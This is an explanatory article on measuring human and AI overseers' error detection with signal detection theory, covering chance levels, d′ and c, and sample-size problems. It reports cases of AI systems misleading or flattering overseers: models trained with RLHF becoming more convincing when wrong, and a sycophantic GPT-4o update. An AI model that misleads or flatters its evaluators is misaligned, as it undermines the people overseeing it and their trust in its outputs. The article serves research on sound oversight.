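# When human overseers score below chance at judging AI outputs

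## What does it mean for a human overseer to score below chance?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. For example, a radiologist might recheck a scan that software has marked as clear, or a programmer might review code that a language model wrote. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list error detection as one of the overseer's main tasks, which means noticing that a system has behaved inadequately and deciding whether to override it. They add that overseers can easily fail at this.

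In an oversight evaluation, researchers measure how well people detect errors by giving them AI outputs whose correctness the researchers already know. In some of these evaluations, people have done worse than they would have by tossing a coin. Someone who knows nothing about the subject should get about half the verdicts right by guessing, so ignorance alone does not easily explain a score that stays below half.

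### How an oversight evaluation works

The experimenter assembles a set of items, each pairing a question or task with an AI system's output. An answer key records which outputs are correct. An overseer, or rater, judges whether each output is correct without seeing the key. The overseer's score is the share of these judgments that match the key.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an evaluation of this kind with 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each item showed a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers, and a language model's choice between them with an argument in its favour. The evaluators had three minutes to rate their confidence that the model was right on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers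 counted anything above 50% as approval. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had worked on the same questions without a time limit. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so they had a reason to be accurate. In a parallel task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on test cases of their own.

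The gap between three minutes and unlimited time is deliberate. Overseers are usually short of time at work, and the evaluation is meant to measure what they catch under that pressure.

Overseers' verdicts affect more than the output being judged, because developers also train models on them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to build a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of the feedback for the latest models comes from people and how much from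 other AI systems. But when people approve wrong outputs and their approval is used in training, the training strengthens whatever made those outputs attractive. As Lambert notes, a preferred answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a widely used model. Training for the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI says that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift.

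### Chance level depends on the format

Chance level is the expected score from guessing without information. It is 50% on a choice between two answers and 25% on a choice among four, so a score of 40% is below chance on a two-answer test but above chance on a four-answer one. Wen and colleagues used questions that originally had four answers each and cut them to two, which raised chance level from 25% to 50%.

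Tests that ask for approval or rejection also have two possible verdicts, but people can guess in different ways. A rater who flips a coin scores 50% on average, whatever the mix of correct and incorrect outputs. A rater who approves everything gets every correct output right and every incorrect one wrong, so that rater's score equals the base rate, the share of outputs in the test that are correct. If a share *b* of the outputs is correct and a rater approves a share *a* of them at random, the expected score is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The table gives expected scores out of 100 for four raters who have no information.

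| Rater | 80 of 100 outputs correct | 50 of 100 correct | 30 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Approves everything | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Approves four in five at random | 68 | 50 | 38 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 50 | 70 |

A score of 30% can thus come from someone who never read the outputs. Although it is below 50%, it is not evidence that the wrong outputs looked better than the right ones. Every uninformed rater has the same expected score only when correct and incorrect outputs are equally common.

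The opposite mistake is to look only at the incorrect outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after the researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Although 44% is below 50%, they did better than chance, because a rater without information would have objected to both kinds equally often. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on correct outputs (90%) and on incorrect ones (44%), was 67%. For all four raters in the table, balanced accuracy is 50% whatever the base rate.

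### Why ignorance cannot explain a reliably low score

On a test of 100 outputs, 50 correct and 50 incorrect, a rater with no information has an expected score of 50 however many she approves, because her approvals will tend to fall equally on correct and incorrect outputs. A rater who approves 25 of the correct outputs and 35 of the incorrect ones scores 40, with 25 right approvals and 15 right rejections. Reversing all her verdicts would give a score of 60.

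Verdicts made by coin flip are still random when reversed. But if this rater's pattern holds up in a long enough test or when someone repeats the test, her verdicts contain information about which outputs are correct, and that information points the wrong way. Of the 60 outputs she approved, 25 were correct, and of the 40 she rejected, 25 were also correct, so the outputs she rejected were more likely to be correct than the ones she approved.

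The argument works only if there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. If 30 of 100 outputs are correct, an overseer who approves everything scores 30, and reversing the verdicts would raise the score to 70. But the reversed verdicts simply reject everything, so they don't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones any better than the originals did.

The same reasoning applies to questions with four answers. If a rater picks the correct answer only 10% of the time, someone who discarded her pick and guessed among the remaining three would be right 30% of the time (90% divided by three), compared with 25% for blind guessing. In either format, the reversal shows that the rater's verdicts contain information, but it doesn't yet provide a remedy, because nobody can tell that the verdicts need reversing without an answer key.

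### A parallel from feigned memory loss

Forensic psychologists have used the same reasoning on suspects who claim to have forgotten a crime. In symptom validity testing, the examiner asks questions about the crime, each with one correct answer and one equally plausible incorrect answer. A suspect who remembers nothing should get about half right, but one who remembers and wants to hide it tends to avoid the correct answers and may score well below half.

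In *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, Jelicic (2018) reports the case of a 29-year-old man who said he did not remember stabbing his girlfriend. Forensic investigators had reconstructed the killing, and neither he nor his lawyer had seen the reconstruction. The examiners used it to write 25 two-choice questions and asked ten forensic psychologists to pick the more plausible answer to each. They dropped five questions because one answer seemed more plausible than the other. The man answered 14 of the remaining 20 wrongly. Someone guessing would get at least 14 wrong a little under 6% of the time.

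Jelicic goes too far in concluding that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. That figure is the probability of such a score if the man was guessing. The probability that he was guessing, given the score, also depends on how common feigning is and on the other evidence. In this case, he also scored 32 on a questionnaire for feigned symptoms, where 17 already counts as suspicious.

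The method misses many feigners. In *Symptom validity testing of feigned amnesia for a mock crime*, 39 students committed a staged crime and then pretended to have forgotten it, and 59% of them scored below chance on 25 questions. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) puts the detection rate in laboratory studies at 40% to 60%, while the test correctly clears about 95% of genuine cases. Many of the feigners it misses deliberately mix right and wrong answers, so a score near 50% does not prove that the person knows nothing. The same caution applies to overseers, but for a different reason. A rater can also score 50% if the outputs guide them well on some items and mislead them on others.

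The parallel with overseers fails because the suspect knows the correct answer and chooses the other one, while the overseer does not know it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, overseers also earned more by finding it. Jelicic's claim that only someone who answers wrongly on purpose can perform below chance holds only if the two answers are equally plausible to a person without the memory, which is why the examiners needed their panel of psychologists. An oversight evaluation cannot impose that condition, because AI outputs come with arguments, quotations and confident wording, and the test is partly meant to measure how convincing the wrong ones look.

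The misleading information therefore lies both in the outputs and in how people read them. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues, observable features that bear on whether something is wrong. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Suppose she takes a quotation from the source as a sign of care. If the incorrect outputs in the test contain more quotations than the correct ones, she will score lower the more consistently she relies on this sign.

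### Four explanations for a score under 50%

Misleading outputs are only one possible explanation for a below-chance score, and several explanations can apply to the same test. The simplest alternative is chance variation, which can much more easily account for a 40% score on a short test than on a long one. Someone flipping a coin would get 8 or fewer verdicts right out of 20 about one time in four, but 40 or fewer out of 100 only about three times in a hundred.

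Another is response bias, a general lean towards approving or rejecting. The table above shows how a habit of approval produces a low score when most outputs are wrong. Overseers can also lean towards rejecting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports 4,551 judgments by AI systems checking compliance work. Elaborate records of how the work had been done made susceptible systems reject correct work, but did not make the systems miss more errors. Signal detection theory can show this where a plain accuracy figure could not, because it measures the lean (the criterion, *c*) separately from the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones (discrimination, *d′*).

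The test itself may also be flawed. The answer key may contain errors, the questions may be ambiguous, or the experimenter may have chosen items because they fool people. If the examiners in Jelicic's case had kept the five lopsided questions, a man with real amnesia could have lost points by choosing what sounded likely. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the wrong answer that had attracted the most votes. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it makes the score a weak guide to how often overseers would err on ordinary questions.

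The remaining possibility is that the outputs were misleading, meaning that incorrect ones had features that made overseers more likely to approve them than correct ones. This explanation worries researchers who study RLHF. Wen and colleagues found that in one of their set-ups, the share of mistaken verdicts rose from 42.9% before RLHF to 58.5% after it.

### Wrong, misleading and deceptive

An output is wrong if it disagrees with a sound answer key. Many wrong outputs mislead nobody. For example, a reviewer will not approve a program that crashes the first time they run it. "Misleading" describes an output's effect on overseers, and an output can have that effect even if nobody intended it.

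Calling an output "deceptive" is a stronger claim, and there is no agreement about what it requires. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the standard view in philosophy is that deceiving means intentionally causing someone to form a false belief, so misleading someone by accident does not count. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention and defines deception as behaviour that induces false beliefs and produces outcomes in line with the system's objectives. A wrong answer that wins approval because training rewarded approval might be deceptive under the survey's definition, but under the philosophers' definition it would be deceptive only if the system intended to cause a false belief.

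*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes error from deception by what caused the output. A language model may repeat a misconception because the patterns it learned favour the false statement. It might also favour a false statement because the statement is expected to mislead. An overseer could approve the same sentence in either case, so her verdict doesn't show which cause produced it. Evidence about the cause has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's internals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes determine what a system assesses to be true, and can then separate dishonesty from incompetence. Where they cannot, it calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined".

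Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they studied "unintended", meaning that the developers, who used a standard training method, did not set out to produce a misleading model. Neither the term nor the evaluators' error rates can show whether the model had any aim of its own.

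## How does signal detection theory separate misleading outputs from a habit of approving?

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study how people pick out a faint light or sound from background noise. A listener who reports a tone on every trial never misses one, however poor her hearing, so the number of tones she catches is a poor measure of her hearing. The theory therefore measures her ability to tell tones from noise (discrimination) separately from her tendency to report a tone (response bias).

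Researchers have since applied the theory to memory, medical diagnosis and lie detection. Vuorre (2017) writes in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* that it has spread so widely because it works even when nobody knows which cues people rely on. This makes it suitable for oversight evaluations, where the experimenter rarely knows why an answer seemed right to an overseer.

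### From impressions to verdicts

Signal detection theory breaks each verdict into two steps. First, the overseer forms an impression of how correct the output is. This impression may draw on the wording, a quotation or a half-remembered fact, but the theory represents it as a single number, higher for outputs that seem more correct. She then approves the output if that number is above her threshold and rejects it otherwise.

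People's impressions vary even among outputs that are all correct, and the same person may get a different impression of the same output on another day. The theory therefore assumes that impressions of correct outputs form one bell curve (a normal distribution) and impressions of incorrect outputs form another. Vuorre chooses this shape because many small, independent influences tend to add up to a bell curve. In the simplest version of the theory, the two curves are equally wide.

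If the overseer can partly tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, the curve for correct outputs lies further towards the high end. The curves usually still overlap, so with any threshold within the overlap, she approves some incorrect outputs and rejects some correct ones.

An overseer's verdicts can change for two reasons. The distance between the curves for correct and incorrect outputs may change because the outputs look different to her. Or she may move her threshold for approval, for example because rejecting an output creates extra work or because her manager has told her that most outputs are fine. A habit of approving is a low threshold. Truth bias, in research on lie detection, is a similar tendency to believe people. Misleading outputs affect the curves rather than the threshold. If incorrect outputs look better on average than correct ones, the curves have swapped places, and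 changing her threshold cannot restore their order.

### Calculating *d′* and *c*

The experimenter can observe only the overseer's approvals, not her impressions or threshold. The approvals give two rates. The true approval rate *T* is the share of correct outputs that she approves, and the false approval rate *F* is the share of incorrect outputs that she approves.

The function *z* converts these rates into positions on a standard bell curve, which has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The value *z*(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about +1 and *z*(16%) is about −1.

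Now place the centre of the curve for incorrect outputs at 0 and the centre of the curve for correct outputs at *d′*, and call the threshold *k*. The false approval rate is the share of the incorrect curve above *k*, which means that *z*(*F*) = −*k*. The correct curve has its centre at *d′*, so *z*(*T*) = *d′* − *k*. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the threshold:

*d′* = *z*(*T*) − *z*(*F*)

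Discrimination measures how much more often an overseer approves correct outputs than incorrect ones. It is zero when she approves both equally often, and negative when she approves incorrect ones more often.

Response bias, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the threshold. The midpoint is at *d′*/2, so *c* is *k* − *d′*/2, which works out as:

*c* = −½ [*z*(*T*) + *z*(*F*)]

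A negative *c* means that the threshold is below the midpoint and the overseer leans towards approving, while a positive *c* means that she leans towards rejecting.

The formulas break down if an overseer approves all of the correct outputs or none of the incorrect ones, because *z*(100%) and *z*(0%) are infinite. This happens often in short tests. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of outputs. Someone who approves 10 correct outputs out of 10 then gets a rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%, while someone who approves 100 out of 100 gets about 99.5%. The correction makes *d′* calculable, but near-perfect performance then produces a larger *d′* on a longer test.

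Readers also have to check how a paper defines its terms. Many papers on oversight, including the one by Peh and colleagues, treat the flaw as the signal, so a "hit" is a rejected error and a "false alarm" is a rejected correct output. Counting rejections instead of approvals leaves *d′* unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*, so a negative *c* means a lean towards rejecting. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula for *c*, as Vuorre notes.

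### Two raters who score under 50%

The rater in Case A approves 90% of correct outputs and 75% of incorrect ones. The rater in Case B approves 48% of correct outputs and 65% of incorrect ones. The table shows each rater's discrimination, response bias and expected accuracy on tests with different base rates.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| True approval rate | 90% | 48% |
| False approval rate | 75% | 65% |
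| Discrimination (*d′*) | +0.61 | −0.44 |
| Response bias (*c*) | −0.98 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy if 30% of outputs are correct | 44.5% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy if 50% are correct | 57.5% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy if 80% are correct | 77.0% | 45.4% |

Accuracy is an average of the rater's accuracy on correct outputs, *T*, and her accuracy on incorrect outputs, 1 − *F*, weighted by how common each kind is. If a share *b* of the outputs is correct:

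accuracy = *bT* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*)

In Case A, with a base rate of 30%, the rater's accuracy is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 44.5%. Correct outputs look better to her than incorrect ones, but she still scores under 50% because she approves most outputs when most are wrong. She would have scored above 50% if more than about 38% of the outputs had been correct.

Only Case B shows below-chance discrimination. This rater scores 41.5% on a balanced set, and she would stay under 50% at any base rate because she is wrong more often than right on both kinds of output. Confidence that her true *d′* is below zero depends on how many verdicts were used to calculate the percentages.

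A rater can also have below-chance discrimination and still score above 50% on accuracy. Suppose she approves 80% of correct outputs and 90% of incorrect ones. Her *d′* is −0.44, as in Case B, but if 80% of the outputs are correct, her accuracy is 66%. An evaluation that reported only her accuracy would not show that wrong outputs looked better to her.

The two cases also respond differently to a change of threshold. Peh and colleagues give the formula for the best threshold. Restated in terms of approval, and treating every mistake as equally costly, it tells the rater to approve an output only if her impression is at least (1 − *b*)/*b* times as typical of correct outputs as of incorrect ones. With a base rate of 30%, that ratio is about 2.3. Following the rule, the rater in Case A would approve only 14% of correct outputs and 4% of incorrect ones. Her accuracy would rise from 44.5% to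 71%, with no improvement in her ability to tell the outputs apart. (Rejecting everything would have earned her 70%, which shows how little a *d′* of 0.61 is worth here.)

In Case B, she scores below 50% on a balanced set whatever threshold she uses. She can get close to 50% only by approving or rejecting nearly everything.

Balanced accuracy equals ½ + (*T* − *F*)/2, so it is under 50% whenever *d′* is negative and shows the direction without the bell curves. It is less reliable for comparing two groups because it also depends on the threshold. With a *d′* of 1 and no lean either way, an overseer approves 69% of correct outputs and 31% of incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 69%. If her *d′* stays at 1 but she lowers her threshold until *c* is −1, she approves 93% of correct outputs and 69% of incorrect ones, and her balanced accuracy falls to 62%.

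### Why a test needs correct outputs as well

Some evaluations include only incorrect outputs, or report results only for those. But a false approval rate alone is compatible with any value of *d′*. The rater in Case A approves 75% of incorrect outputs. If she also approved 75% of correct ones, her *d′* would be zero, and if she approved 60% of them, it would be −0.42. Her accuracy on incorrect outputs would be 25% either way.

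The false approval rate fixes the threshold relative to the curve for incorrect outputs, but it doesn't determine where the curve for correct outputs lies. So if overseers approve a larger share of incorrect outputs than they did last year, the outputs may have become more misleading, or the overseers may have become more lenient about everything. Only their verdicts on correct outputs can distinguish these explanations.

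Testing only incorrect outputs also gives people the wrong incentive. Peh and colleagues, who are designing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, point out that scoring only the errors a candidate catches "rewards suspicion". A candidate who rejects everything gets full marks. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend mixing true but surprising statements with the errors and requiring candidates to leave the true ones alone.

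Even when a set includes both correct and incorrect outputs, the overall *d′* can hide a subset that misleads overseers. Suppose overseers approve 70% of correct outputs, 20% of clumsy incorrect outputs, and 90% of persuasive incorrect outputs. If the incorrect outputs are half clumsy and half persuasive, the overall false approval rate is 55% and *d′* is +0.40. If only the persuasive incorrect outputs are counted, *d′* is −0.76. Experimenters who suspect that a particular feature misleads people need to calculate *d′* separately for the outputs that have it.

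### Choosing between two outputs

One way to remove the threshold is to show the overseer a correct and an incorrect output side by side and ask her which is correct, so that she cannot approve both. The theory assumes that she picks the one that makes the better impression, so a score below 50% means the incorrect output usually made the better impression.

The difference between the two impressions has an average of *d′*, and its standard deviation is √2 because both impressions vary. Therefore, *d′* = √2 × *z*(accuracy). The rater in Case A would be right about 67% of the time on such a test, and the rater in Case B about 38%. A rater could still habitually choose whichever output comes first, so the experimenter should put the correct output first half the time.

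The questions in the study by Wen and colleagues had two answer options, but the evaluators rated only the one the model had chosen. The task was therefore an approval test, in which a tendency to approve can affect the score.

### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

An overseer's true and false approval rates describe her performance at one threshold. If she moved the threshold while the outputs looked the same to her, both rates would rise or fall together. Plotting the true approval rate against the false approval rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The table lists some points on the curves for the two cases.

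| False approval rate | True approval rate, Case A | True approval rate, Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47% | 13% |
| 50% | 73% | 33% |
| 65% | 84% | 48% |
| 75% | 90% | 59% |

An overseer who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones falls on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The curve for Case A runs above the diagonal, and Case B's runs below it.

An experimenter can obtain such a curve by asking for confidence ratings, without persuading anyone to change their threshold. Vuorre explains that each of the four boundaries between steps on a five-step scale can serve as a threshold. The experimenter first counts only the most confident ratings as approval, then the top two steps, and so on, which yields four pairs of rates from the same verdicts. Wen and colleagues collected ratings on a five-step scale but used only one of the four possible thresholds, at 50%.

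The area under the ROC curve summarises discrimination across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output makes a better impression on the overseer than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This is also the expected score on the side-by-side test, so it is about 67% in Case A and 38% in Case B. An area under 50% means the overseer ranks outputs worse than chance.

### When one kind of output varies more than the other

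The formula for *d′* assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Vuorre reports that experiments have repeatedly contradicted this assumption. In memory research, for example, the impressions left by items people have seen before usually vary more than those left by new items. Nobody has shown that the same holds for correct AI outputs, but it seems plausible, since some correct answers are obviously right and others look strange to a non-expert.

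Unequal widths can produce a negative *d′* by themselves. Suppose correct and incorrect outputs look equally good on average, but impressions of correct outputs have a standard deviation of 1.5 and impressions of incorrect ones have a standard deviation of 1. A lenient overseer, with a threshold one unit below the average, approves 75% of correct outputs and 84% of incorrect ones, so the usual formula gives a *d′* of −0.33. With a threshold one unit above the average, she would approve 25% of correct outputs and 16% of incorrect ones, and *d′* would be +0.33.

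The sign of *d′* now depends on the threshold, which the calculation was supposed to prevent. The lenient overseer approves more wrong outputs than right ones, so her verdicts are a poor safeguard. But this happens because she rejects the strange-looking correct answers at the bottom of a wide curve, not because wrong outputs generally look better to her.

Confidence ratings can reveal this problem, but approve-or-reject verdicts cannot, because they give only two rates, which are too few to estimate two widths, a distance and a threshold. In this example, the ROC curve crosses the diagonal, and the area under it is 50%. An evaluator who finds a negative *d′* among overseers with a strong lean towards approving should therefore check the ratings before concluding that the outputs are misleading. With many raters and items, researchers usually estimate all of these quantities together in a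 regression, as Vuorre's tutorial explains.

### What researchers have found with the model

Langer, Baum and Schlicker's conceptual paper *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) proposes signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight of AI. They argue that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, and that researchers should study separately what affects an overseer's sensitivity to errors and what affects her tendency to report them. The task, the AI system and the overseer can all influence either.

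The idea can be extended from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. The experimenter must first choose a standard of fairness, since people disagree about what is fair. Under a different standard, some outputs would move from "correct" to "incorrect" in the answer key, and an overseer's *d′* could change even if her verdicts stayed the same.

**AI overseers reading longer accounts of the work.** *Beyond Accuracy* applied the theory to five language models that judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each task gave a list of requirements, such as low prices and good service, and real customer reviews. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or violated exactly one, in which case one of the reviews shown always revealed the violation.

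The researchers varied the procedural trace, a written account of how the assistant supposedly reached its recommendation. Every model judged every task with no trace, with a four-step summary, and with each of two longer traces. The detailed trace went through the requirements one by one, and the most elaborate version also claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the wrong recommendation violated. The table shows results from the runs in which the reviews omitted the restaurant's name. The paper treats the flaw as the signal, so the values of *c* here have the opposite sign from the published ones.

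| Trace | Accuracy | True approval rate | False approval rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61% | 1% | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 75% | 50% | 1% | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 40% | 0% | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| Detailed, with double-check | 70% | 40% | 0% | 2.68 | +1.58 |

Accuracy fell by ten points, entirely because the judges rejected more correct work. The effect was largest for Qwen3-Next-80B, which rejected 58% of correct recommendations when shown no trace and 96% when shown the most elaborate one. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. Adding the restaurant's name to each review sharply reduced wrongful rejections, although three of the five models still made more of them as the trace got longer.

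The evidence for a shift in threshold is strong, but the exact values of *d′* are much less reliable. With a detailed trace, the judges missed none of roughly 285 errors, so *d′* depends largely on the correction for extreme rates. If they had missed none of 2,850, *d′* would have been about 3.3. The errors were also easy to find because the evidence against them was clearly visible, so the experiment cannot show whether a long trace would help to conceal a subtle error.

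Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested 290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with ten practice trials that gave feedback and ten test trials that did not. One group worked unaided. Three groups received a recommendation from a simulated AI aid that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The remaining group used a "hypothesis-driven" aid that offered tools for exploring the evidence but made no recommendation.

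The groups differed significantly in their decision threshold, *c*, but not in accuracy or *d′*. People working unaided had a *c* of about +1.16. It was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tools. People with a recommendation therefore needed less evidence before declaring a theme present, but they were still cautious, because their *c* stayed above zero.

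With the hypothesis-driven aid, *c* was 0.09 lower than without help, and Benk and Miller could not distinguish this from no effect. The data only weakly support their conclusion that this kind of aid preserves people's standards of evidence, because the difference between the hypothesis-driven aid and a plain recommendation was 0.10, and the standard error of each estimate was 0.06. Ten trials per phase is also very few for measuring one person's *d′*, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in discrimination.

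The main limitation for oversight is that the signal was the presence of a theme, not the correctness of the AI's advice. A lower *c* meant that people said "present" more readily, which does not directly show that they approved more of the aid's mistakes.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how people responded to correct and incorrect AI advice by reanalysing ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The participants included dermatologists looking at skin lesions and members of the public judging news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's own judgment, people switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

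Those averages correspond to a *d′* of about +0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63. People were slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they leaned heavily towards rejecting advice of either kind. This is the reverse of a habit of approving, but it applies only to disputes, where following the AI meant giving up an answer that the person had already settled on, or probably would have.

Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles each dispute. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. If siding with the AI counts as approval, *d′* is about +0.48, barely higher than before, while *c* drops to about −0.31. Yet the share of disputes decided correctly rises from roughly 52% to 62%. Berger and colleagues attribute the weaker results of direct advice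 to both poor discrimination and too little reliance on the AI, but on these averages, the difference in threshold accounts for nearly all of the gap.

The balance differs from task to task. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51% of the time, so people could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. In a dataset on the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so accepting more advice would not have helped. To improve, people would have needed to become much better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

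## When is a score under 50% more than chance variation or a flaw in the test?

Someone guessing on 92 two-choice questions will get 46 right on average, but rarely exactly 46. The binomial test gives the probability that guessing would produce a score at least as far from 50% as the observed one. By convention, researchers reject guessing as an explanation if this probability is below 5%. They usually use a two-sided test, which counts unusually high scores as well as low ones, unless they decided before seeing the data to look only for low scores.

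A guesser's score on *n* two-choice questions has a standard error of 50/√*n* percentage points, or 5.2 points for 92 questions. On average, a guesser would get 46 of the 92 right. By exact calculation, the highest score significantly below chance at the 5% level is 36 right answers (39%), because a guesser would land 10 or more away from 46, in either direction, just under 5% of the time. For 37 right answers, which is 9 away, the probability is almost 8%.

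### A test with 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Each of its 92 items is a pair of proposals, and the correct answer is the one an experienced researcher preferred. The judges were 19 language models rather than people, but the binomial test works the same way for both. Baig and colleagues showed each model every pair in both orders, with and without the question that prompted the proposals, and averaged its stated preferences into one verdict per pair.

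The models scored between 41% and 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Seven models scored under 50%, but none scored low enough to rule out guessing. The lowest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got about 38 pairs right. A guesser would do that badly or worse about 6% of the time, and would land at least that far from the expected 46, in either direction, about 12% of the time. Baig and colleagues describe the best model, Claude Fable 5, as narrowly above chance, but its 60% is about 55 right answers, and the exact test requires 56 to rule out guessing.

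### How many judgments a test needs

A judge whose score is compatible with guessing may still have a real tendency to choose wrongly, which a short test can easily miss. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a rater whose true accuracy is *p*, the number of independent judgments needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at 5% is approximately:

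*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (0.5 − *p*)²

| True accuracy | Judgments needed for 80% power | Power with 92 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 780 | 15% |
| 41.5% | 270 | 36% |
| 40% | 195 | 47% |
| 35% | 85 | 83% |

The rater in Case B scores 41.5% on a balanced test, as do the evaluators in one of Wen and colleagues' set-ups after RLHF. A test the size of TASTE would miss an effect this large nearly two-thirds of the time.

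Short tests also lead researchers to overestimate the effects they do detect. With 92 items, only scores of 39% or lower count as reliably below chance. If a judge's true accuracy is 45%, any score that low understates it by about six points or more.

When overseers approve or reject single outputs, the test should compare their true and false approval rates, not their overall score with 50%. Fisher's exact test does this for a single rater. The rater in the first section approved 25 of 50 correct outputs and 35 of 50 incorrect ones. If her approvals had nothing to do with correctness, a gap at least that large would arise about 7% of the time, so her 100 verdicts alone don't establish that she discriminates worse than chance.

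### Why 780 judgments may be worth only 90

These figures all assume that the judgments are independent, like coin tosses. In practice, each rater judges many outputs, and if she misunderstands the task, she will probably misjudge many of them. Several raters also judge the same output, and a persuasive error in it will probably fool more than one of them.

Items can also overlap. The 92 pairs in TASTE come from 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs. A judge who overrates one weak proposal could therefore get ten pairs wrong, which is the difference between a guesser's average of 46 and the limit of 36. Before Baig and colleagues capped appearances at ten, one proposal was in 40 of 166 pairs. The overlap also affected individual results. Claude Haiku 4.5 did surprisingly well, but its performance dropped noticeably when the researchers removed the proposals that appeared most often.

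A standard formula estimates how much information is lost when raters judge the same outputs repeatedly. If each output receives *m* judgments, and the correctness of any two judgments of the same output has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* judgments are worth about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Suppose 39 raters each judge the same 20 outputs. If the correlation is 0.2, their 780 judgments are worth about 91 independent ones. Adding raters would barely help, because even an unlimited number of judgments of these 20 outputs would be worth no more than 100 independent ones.

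This loss matters when the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about outputs in general. If she only wants to know how people judge these 20 outputs, the differences between them are not a source of error.

### A model with raters and items

Researchers on lie detection have the same problem, because many judges watch the same few videos. They typically calculate one score per judge and run a standard test on the scores. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, object that this treats the videos as if they were alike, an error statisticians call the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Some people look dishonest whether or not they are lying, and in a short test, a few such people can determine the result.

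Zloteanu and Vuorre recommend a mixed model, a regression that estimates the differences between judges and between videos together with *d′* and *c*. In terms of approving AI outputs, their basic model for rater *r* and output *i* is:

*z*(probability of approval) = −*c* + *a*ᵣ + *s*ᵢ + (*d′* + *b*ᵣ)*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is +½ for a correct output and −½ for an incorrect one. The term *a*ᵣ is how much more lenient this rater is than average, *b*ᵣ is how much better she tells correct outputs from incorrect ones, and *s*ᵢ is how much more acceptable this output looks than others of its kind. If all three are zero, the equation reduces to the formulas for *d′* and *c* in the previous section. In the model, each of the three follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a width estimated from the data.

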